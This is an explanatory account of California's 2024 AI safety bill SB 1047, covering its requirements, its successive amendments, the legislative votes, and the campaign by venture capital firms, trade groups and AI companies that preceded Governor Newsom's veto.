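# The 2024 industry campaign against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

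## What SB 1047 required and how it passed

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to test them for catastrophic risks, publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disaster. Venture capital firms, technology companies, trade groups, academics and members of Congress campaigned against it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

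State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, with three fellow Democrats as coauthors. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. California bills also have "sponsors", outside groups that help write a bill and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing, lists the supporters registered by mid-June. They included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation, AI safety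 organizations such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, and a number of small AI companies. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

### The harms and the models

The bill dealt with catastrophe and left the everyday complaints about AI, such as deepfakes, bias and copyright, to other laws. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of "critical harm":

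- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime in a person, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
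- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused it or "materially enabled" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a public textbook would not have exposed its developer to liability. It also excluded harm that did not result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The bill does not define two of its key phrases, "mass casualties" and "unreasonable risk".

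The bill applied to "covered models", those whose training both used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step by a computer. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations threshold every year. It had no power to change the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. If falling prices had brought the cost of a training run above 10^26 operations down to $60 million, the bill would not have covered a new model of that size unless the legislature lowered the dollar threshold.

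In 2024, SB 1047 would have applied only to future models. The committee staff estimated that the most advanced systems were at about a tenth of the bill's threshold. In August, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that no available model exceeded the threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's.

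The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behavior or abilities. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. A company that fell short of either threshold took on none of those duties, and the original developer had to account for what others might do to its model.

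The committee staff doubted in June whether a developer could do that. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenAI's own guidance, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The training data would be about 65 million times larger than that. The bill's fine-tuning threshold, however, was almost a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. The staff proposed letting the state revise the threshold as evidence came in.

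Under the bill's final wording, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counts as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves a copy fine-tuned for less money in no category. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the developer's safety plan still had to deal with "post-training modifications", which under the bill include fine-tuning.

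### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity to prevent theft or tampering. The protections had to be appropriate to the risk and account for skilled, well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the covered model and any derivatives, to the extent that it controlled them. It was also supposed to consider whether a shutdown would itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

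The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's central document. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. It had to include a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and list the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and send a copy to the state attorney general, who could ask for the full version. No official had to approve the protocol before training began. The state's role was to enforce the protocol and the standard of care behind it.

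Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

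After release the obligations ran on for as long as the model stayed in use:

- **Statements of compliance.** The chief technology officer or someone more senior signed one within 30 days of release and another every year.
- **Audits.** From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor checked the developer's compliance annually, and the developer published a redacted report.
- **Incident reports.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's parameters or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.
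- **Whistleblowers.** A developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisors, and it covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who used it every month.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and the bill told courts to consider four factors in applying it: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. No single factor was decisive, so the quality of the protocol alone would not determine whether a developer won or lost.

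The attorney general could enforce these requirements through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

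The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's run. To count as a cluster under the bill, a system had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. Another provision concerned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to the hardware that large companies buy for themselves. The bill created only a 14-member consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California, and even that depended on the legislature funding it.

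### The versions of the text

The legislature printed twelve versions of SB 1047: the introduced bill, ten amended versions, and the final enrolled copy. Several of the amendments changed whom the bill covered or what penalties a developer risked, so the accuracy of a claim about the bill depends on which version was in print when the claim was made. For example, a critic who wrote that developers would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury was correct in July, but that requirement was gone by August 20.

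| Provision | Passed by the Senate in May (print of May 16) | As amended in June (print of June 20) | As finally passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, *or* enough computing power to expect performance like that of a 2024 model of that size | More than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuning threshold | None; any modified copy remained a "derivative model" | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
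| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to win an exemption; "reasonable assurance" in the protocol | "Reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" | "Reasonable care" |
| Perjury | Certifications to the state under penalty of perjury | As in May | No perjury clause; a signed statement of compliance |
| Shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives, on all computers in a person's "custody, control, or possession" | Training, the covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Training, plus the model and derivatives, both only where "controlled by a developer" |
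| Supervising body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models; no Division |
| Could the attorney general sue before harm? | Yes, including for civil penalties | Yes, including for civil penalties | Yes, for a court order; civil penalties only after harm or on an imminent threat to public safety |

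The Senate's version relied on a "limited duty exemption" that later versions dropped. A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to having one, could certify this to the state and avoid most of the duties. The Senate's version also had a second test for which models it covered. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations still counted if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. As training methods improved, this test would have covered steadily cheaper models, with no minimum cost.

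Wiener removed that alternative on June 5. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), replaced the "or" with an "and" and added the $100 million condition. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this the change that "severely weakens" the bill. The text alone seems to support that view, because SB 1047 could now cover only the handful of companies able to spend $100 million on one training run.

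The same version of the bill also changed the rules for open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. It exempted copies released under a general license from the shutdown requirement. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* connects this change to concerns among supporters of open models that only closed models could comply. The bill also stopped treating a copy as the original developer's once it had been retrained with at least a quarter of the original computing power. Two weeks later, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced that fraction.

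The second June rewrite came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on June 18, and it removed the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not know until they had trained it. The committee staff agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. With the exemption gone, however, every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and carry out tests, which the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted.

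That was one of several places where amendments made the bill stricter. The June 5 print required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which committee staff read as requiring only that a company try not to. The committee changed the wording to "shall not". It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and call the copy an exempt derivative, and it made optional audits compulsory from 2028. The committee reworded the shutdown duty as well, which the June 5 print had already limited to machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. For derivatives, the duty now depended on whether the developer controlled the copy.

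The largest set of changes appeared on August 19, after Wiener had taken advice from industry. The official summaries on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and sent the division's incident reports and compliance statements to the attorney general instead. The bill still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it now defined this as a risk that a model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, rather than "can cause or enable" one. Tech Policy Press also lists the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, a new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and a reduction in the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before harm occurred. Again, one change made the bill stricter, moving compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

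News of an amendment usually came out before the amended text was published. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the August changes on Thursday, August 15, and the new text was published on Monday, August 19. During those four days, an opponent could know that the perjury clause was being removed while the published bill still contained it.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from Plural Policy's *SB 1047* (2024), a history drawn from the legislature's own website. All are in 2024.

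- **February 7:** Wiener introduces the bill, which in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) still has "Systems" in its title where later prints have "Models".
- **March 20:** Wiener's first amendments appear in print.
- **April 2:** The Senate Judiciary Committee passes the bill 9–0. The amended text appears on April 8.
- **April 16:** A further print, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renames what had been a "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption".
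- **April 23:** The Senate Governmental Organization Committee passes the bill 11–0. Wiener amends it again on April 30.
- **May 16:** The Senate Appropriations Committee passes it 5–0, with amendments.
- **May 21:** The full Senate passes it 32–1.
- **June 5:** Wiener's amendments add the $100 million condition.
- **June 18:** The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passes the bill 8–0. Its amendments appear on June 20.
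- **July 2:** The Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it 9–1. The July 3 print rewrites the enforcement provisions and gives the Labor Commissioner a role alongside the attorney general.
- **August 15:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it 11–3. The amended text appears on August 19.
- **August 22:** The Assembly makes the last amendments on the floor.
- **August 28:** The Assembly passes the bill 48–16.
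- **August 29:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- **September 9:** The bill goes to the governor.
- **September 29:** Newsom vetoes it.

The legislature's record gives the last two votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, and Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports the same numbers. Press accounts gave the Assembly vote as 41–9 or 49–15, and LegiScan's *Comments* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking service, gives the Senate vote as 29–9. The differences most likely arose because custom lets California legislators add or change a vote after the result, provided the outcome stands. A majority of the 80-member Assembly is 41, so 41–9 looks like the tally when the bill had just enough votes to pass. One member switching from aye to no would turn 49–15 into 48–16.

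Opposition in the Senate also grew. No one voted against the bill in a Senate committee, and one senator did on the floor in May. By the end of August, nine senators opposed it. Yes votes fell only from 32 to 30, so judging by the net figures, most of the new no votes came from senators who had not voted in May.

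## Who opposed the bill and what they had at stake

In early April 2024, SB 1047 had nine registered opponents, all of them trade associations, and 41 registered supporters. By August 28, the day the Assembly passed it, the bill had 159 opponents and 43 supporters. These counts come from the analyses that legislative staff write before hearings and votes, which CalMatters reproduces.

### How the opposition grew

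The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the opposition at the first hearing as the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and "a coalition of industry associations". The coalition included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and groups for advertisers and market researchers.

Startups account for most of the growth after that. About 130 of the 159 opponents in August were individual companies, and most of them had probably signed a letter against the bill that Y Combinator organized in June. Y Combinator is an accelerator, which gives young companies money and training in return for a share of the business. More than 100 startups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff were listing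 the startups as opponents by July 2, when the committee heard the bill.

Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, gave a similar account in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. He said the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies, and that the resulting campaign was out of proportion to public opinion. But the supporters had also written joint letters, so the final ratio of more than three to one mainly reflects which side collected more signatures. A startup with a handful of employees also counts as much in that ratio as the California Chamber of Commerce.

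The other names on the August list were a dozen business and trade associations, Y Combinator itself, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, and about ten think tanks and advocacy groups, such as the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

The lists contain mistakes. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears in August as both a supporter and an opponent. The July list includes at least four trade groups twice. It also puts a nonprofit called Q8 Empowering Change under "oppose unless amended", although the same analysis describes the group as willing to support the bill if amended.

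More seriously, the August list omits Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Google, Meta, IBM and OpenAI. Their absence doesn't mean they had dropped their objections, because the list also omits the Service Employees International Union's California council and Consumer Watchdog, which had both registered support by July. On August 28, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that a16z, OpenAI and Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. The July list is the better guide to the largest firms because it separates outright opposition from milder positions.

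### Venture capital and Y Combinator

The venture capital firm a16z was managing $42 billion when it registered its opposition, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a June podcast interview that Pluribus News quotes, a16z general partner Anjney Midha predicted that the bill would "set a precedent for other states" and affect innovation abroad. If other states copied the law, it would matter more to an investor with companies in many places.

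The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6. NVCA (2024) reported that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion in venture capital since 2020, including $31 billion raised by more than 850 of them in 2024. It mainly argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small teams, which might move elsewhere. California relies heavily on capital gains taxes and was running a deficit, so even a small migration could hurt the state's budget.

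Parts of the letter were out of date. NVCA used the bill's title from the February version, attacked the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and said the Frontier Model Division would be in the Department of Technology. By June 20, amendments had removed that requirement and moved the division to another agency. NVCA had probably borrowed from a letter that the trade associations wrote in the spring. Both letters warn of "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" and of "additional burdens on AI developers", and several other sentences match closely. But NVCA's complaint about criminal liability was current, since the perjury clause was still in the bill on August 6.

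Y Combinator had four objections, which the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes:

- People who misuse a language model should be responsible for the harm, rather than the developers who made it.
- A threshold of 10^26 operations was arbitrary and might not track the risks of future models.
- The shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI.
- The language was so vague that officials could later stretch it to cover existing software, such as Google's search algorithm.

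Y Combinator also praised two parts of the bill, the CalCompute public computing cluster and the provisions against anticompetitive conduct.

Two smaller opponents, the research company Answer.AI and the trade group California Life Sciences, registered as "oppose unless amended". California Life Sciences wanted health care exempted from the shutdown requirement, arguing that an emergency shutdown could interrupt diagnosis and patient monitoring. The final bill partly addressed this concern by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

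### The trade groups

The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest coalition against the bill. In a May 8 letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the coalition told senators that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and was the right body to do so. By July the opponents included many business groups with no obvious connection to frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association, the San Juan Capistrano Chamber of Commerce and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that supply roadwork barriers.

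CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on August 23, sets out what the coalition still disliked after the last big round of amendments. CalChamber acknowledged that Wiener had dealt with the perjury clause and with the timing of training. Its remaining objections were these:

- Developers would be liable for harm from models that other people had built on theirs.
- Cloud companies would have to collect personal data from customers and guess at their intentions, which might drive customers to foreign providers.
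- "Critical harm" and "reasonable care" were too vague.
- Computing power and cost were poor measures of danger, so the bill would miss cheap models that could do serious damage.

The objection about computing power was reasonable. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had conceded in June that a model below the threshold might one day cause a critical harm, and that models above it might be harmless.

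The claims about liability and vagueness were weaker. CalChamber compared developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine and were "automatically liable" if someone did. But by then the bill required reasonable care, and legislative staff told the Assembly that it did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for harm that third parties caused. CalChamber also complained that the definition of critical harm covered "automated phishing campaigns", but it covered only those that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. CalChamber's alert also quoted a duty to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although since June the legislature's summaries had referred to training one.

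The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, joined the opposition late. In an August 22 letter to Newsom (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), it accepted that government should regulate AI but called this bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. It was particularly concerned that small businesses would lose access to open-source models, which help them compete with larger companies.

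The Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as center-left, had opposed the bill since the spring. It argued mainly that the harms were speculative and the costs were real. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) is a letter it published on August 28 with seven other groups, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and TechFreedom. TechNet, which represents technology companies, signed CalChamber's joint letter, which complained mainly that developers could not know what the bill's standards required. The Consumer Technology Association also registered its opposition. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the legislature to regulate dangerous uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and large-scale surveillance, instead of the models themselves.

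These groups also let companies oppose the bill without registering a position or defending one in public. A trade group writes to legislators under its own name, and its members' dues help fund the work. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to organizations that did.

Membership in a trade group is weak evidence of what a company thinks, as Transformer cautioned. Companies join for many reasons, and a group may take positions that some members dislike. The Chamber of Progress states that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Anthropic, for example, was on Transformer's list in the summer, but in August it told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having.

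### The large companies and Mozilla

Google and Meta wrote directly to legislators, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes both letters. The table compares the positions companies had registered by July 2 with what they or their owners said separately.

| Company | Registered position, July 2 | Other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Oppose unless amended | The bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places for AI |
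| Meta | Concerns | The bill would deter AI innovation in California |
| IBM | Oppose | The committee's analysis quotes no reason |
| OpenAI | None | Opposed the bill on August 21; regulation should be federal |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple | None | Connected to the opposition through trade groups |
| Anthropic | None | Asked for changes in July; in August, benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| xAI | None | Its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill |

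Microsoft and Amazon do not appear on the April, July or August lists. Both are cloud providers, so the bill's rules on identifying customers would have affected them.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, does not appear on the lists either, but it opposed the bill publicly. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* reports that Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said the wording would probably have shut out anyone building on open-source models, from Meta to universities and nonprofits. He was concerned that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. He also said that Mozilla favored regulating AI and thought California could lead in it, so general hostility to regulation does not easily explain its opposition.

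### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its opposition two days after the amended text came out. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener and copied Newsom and the members of the Assembly (OpenAI 2024). Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion and supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but objected that a state should not be the one to regulate them.

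Kwon argued that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the bill dealt with are matters of national security, and that the people who understand them work for federal agencies. If states competed for the few available specialists, he argued, every agency would have fewer of them and the country would be less safe. He also argued that a single federal framework would help the United States compete with China, whereas a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California.

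Kwon argued that Washington was acting. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, leading companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One backed the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, another provided computing resources for researchers, and the third funded AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the bills would have required a company to test a model or publish a safety plan. He suggested that states handle issues such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centers and power plants.

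Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would have no protection for their data.

Wiener was mostly right about the letter. Kwon did mention three specific features: the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models. But his complaint about each was that a state would be in charge. He did not call any test too hard or any penalty too high, and did not say whether OpenAI would accept the same duties in a federal law. But Wiener went too far in saying that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had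 endorsed only the intent behind "some of its provisions".

Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, had already made voluntarily. Wiener treated these commitments as evidence that companies could comply with a law, but OpenAI argued in its letter that they were a reason to leave the matter to the federal government.

### Anthropic and Elon Musk

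Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, negotiated instead. In July it wrote to Wiener asking for changes, including one that would stop the attorney general from suing a company over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. The August amendments largely met this request by restricting civil penalties before harm had occurred.

It is less clear how much of the rest of the August rewrite came from Anthropic, because Wiener was taking suggestions from several companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, thought the industry had benefited from the rewrite. Its *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes the amended bill as having "a little less teeth" after Anthropic's suggestions.

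Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, according to Pluribus News. This support was cautious and stopped short of campaigning for the bill. Asking for amendments was easily mistaken for opposing the bill, and on August 22 Silicon Republic still counted Anthropic among the opponents.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also backed the bill, in a post on X that Pluribus News called a tepid endorsement. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was an adviser to xAI, according to Fortune (2024). The center's advocacy arm was one of the bill's sponsors.

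### Did the bill serve the large AI companies?

Some opponents claimed that the leading AI companies stood to gain from the bill. They alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant companies shape the rules in their own favor. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the group Freedom with AI, which called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models. According to Transformer, a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" and portrayed the bill as a scheme by market leaders to keep out competitors.

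The public record does not fit the claim that the market leaders wanted the bill. None of the big technology companies had publicly supported it when Transformer examined the claim during the summer. IBM opposed the bill outright, Google opposed it unless amended, and Meta had registered concerns. OpenAI, which led the market and would have had the most to gain from keeping competitors out, came out against it in August.

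Anthropic is the strongest evidence for the charge, since it sells access to closed models and obtained changes it had asked for. But the limit on the attorney general's power to seek penalties applied to every covered developer, so it gave Anthropic no advantage over its competitors. Musk's endorsement is also weak evidence for the charge, since xAI was a newer company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

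The Chamber of Progress argued in the spring that the bill could also protect large companies, even if they hadn't asked for it. At the time, the bill exempted most "derivative models", meaning models built on someone else's, from the duties it placed on developers, so a startup that adapted an existing model would face fewer obligations than one that trained its own from scratch. The Chamber of Progress argued that, over time, this would lead to fewer new models and make developers more dependent on the largest companies.

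The argument had some force at the time, because the spring version of the bill could have covered a startup that found a cheap way to train a powerful model. After the June amendments added the $100 million condition, a newcomer could train its own model for less than that without taking on any of a covered developer's duties. A newcomer that spent more would still have been at some disadvantage, because it would have faced the same audits and paperwork as Google, probably with fewer people to handle them.

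The bill also had a provision that worked directly against the largest companies, which a bill written for their benefit would probably not have included. Through June, it required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could favor the businesses they owned. Y Combinator had praised this provision on competition. It no longer appears in the legislative staff's summary of the final bill.

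### Money and motives

The large developers had the most direct financial interest. They would have had to pay for tests, audits and security, and they risked penalties tied to the cost of training a model. The venture capital firms' interest was less direct. Their returns depend on the value of the companies they own, and most of those were too small for the bill to cover. But if the firms were right that the bill would reduce the supply of open models, startups that relied on those models would have suffered.

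a16z and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer points out. This undermines their claim to speak only for small companies, because OpenAI was one of the companies the bill was most likely to regulate. But it also makes their charge that the bill was regulatory capture harder to explain as self-interest, because a bill that protected the market leaders would have raised the value of their OpenAI shares.

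Klein, speaking for the bill's supporters, told Pluribus News that "a big part of it is dollar sign related" and that venture capitalists were used to gambling on large profits at the expense of safety. Opponents questioned the supporters' motives too. Fortune reports that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism (EA). That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and is strongly concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of such groups supporting the bill, "EA just doing EA things."

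What anyone believed cannot be inferred from interests of this kind alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar businesses, were based in San Francisco, and were likely to train covered models, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the bill within days of each other. Some opponents also had political convictions that fit their investments but went beyond them. After the veto, a16z cofounder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", in a post that Roll Call quotes.

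The groups' responses to later proposals are somewhat better evidence of whether they objected to this bill or to any regulation of frontier models. After the veto, CalChamber asked for future laws with clear definitions that followed national standards and drew on the advice of computer scientists. When the legislature considered a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, CalChamber's coalition took a position of "oppose unless amended" rather than opposing it outright, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed SB 53.

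## The letters, websites, polls and lobbyists

While the bill was in the Senate, most of the resistance was online. By the spring, the newsletter From the New World was urging readers to block it. On May 20, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) published an open letter about "a flurry of posts on social media". He called some of the posts thoughtful and others inaccurate, promised a town hall for people working on AI, and noted that critics still had more than three months to suggest changes. By June 7, AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their efforts against the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024).

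### The June campaign

The organized public campaign took off in the week of June 17, when the bill had its first Assembly hearing. On June 19, a16z posted *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited podcast interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners (Midha, 2024). Midha mainly addressed founders and engineers. He said the bill had "blindsided" startups and their investors, and that no rational founder would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI.

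Midha then asked listeners to read the bill, which he said was not very long. He asked listeners in California to call their Assembly member and request a no vote in August. He also asked everyone to post about the bill on sites such as Twitter, where he said many state and national legislators pay attention to people's opinions.

By about the start of July, a16z also had a campaign website, stopsb1047.com, aimed at voters in general. Transformer reports that it offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. a16z claimed on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

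The Chamber of Progress launched an online petition in the same week as the podcast. It also ran a web page collecting statements from other opponents, including the AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and university laboratories. The page quotes the alliance's complaint that the bill's requirements were "technically infeasible". The Chamber of Progress itself called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News.

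Y Combinator released its letter on June 21. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that more than 140 AI startup founders signed it, and that it was Y Combinator's first public statement on the bill. Y Combinator addressed the letter to two committee chairs, Ash Kalra of the Assembly Judiciary Committee and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of the privacy committee. Bauer-Kahan's committee had passed the bill three days earlier, so Kalra's hearing on July 2 was the next chance to stop it.

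The founders warned that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that they acknowledged Wiener's amendments but said their "core concerns" remained. One was that companies outside California would escape the rules. Their claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" became the most disputed sentence of the campaign. They asked for a more "balanced approach" to regulation.

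Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "grassroots" and said it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". The speed suggests founders were willing to sign, but it also means few of them can have studied the current text, a heavily amended version that the legislature printed on June 20, the day before the letter came out. "Grassroots" also understates Lowe's own part. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) describes orchestrating a California pressure campaign as part of his job, and reports that some people in Silicon Valley quietly thanked him after the veto.

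Google lobbied in a more traditional way. Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June, about three months before the governor had to decide on the bill. She argued that it would undercut innovation and do little about known risks.

### Wiener and a16z trade letters

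When Y Combinator's letter came out, Wiener told Politico that it was a dispute among friends. He was less conciliatory on July 1, the day before the Judiciary Committee hearing. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the two firms "respected, talented organizations" but accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions". The distortions he named were that the bill would send developers to prison for failing to anticipate harm, effectively ban open-source releases, and drive companies out of the state. He called the prison claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic".

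Wiener also complained that neither firm had tried to improve the bill. He said he was still waiting for detailed proposals from both, and that neither had explained how else to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Partly to answer Midha's claim that the bill had caught startups by surprise, he pointed out that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before introducing the bill, and said Y Combinator was among the first organizations he had contacted.

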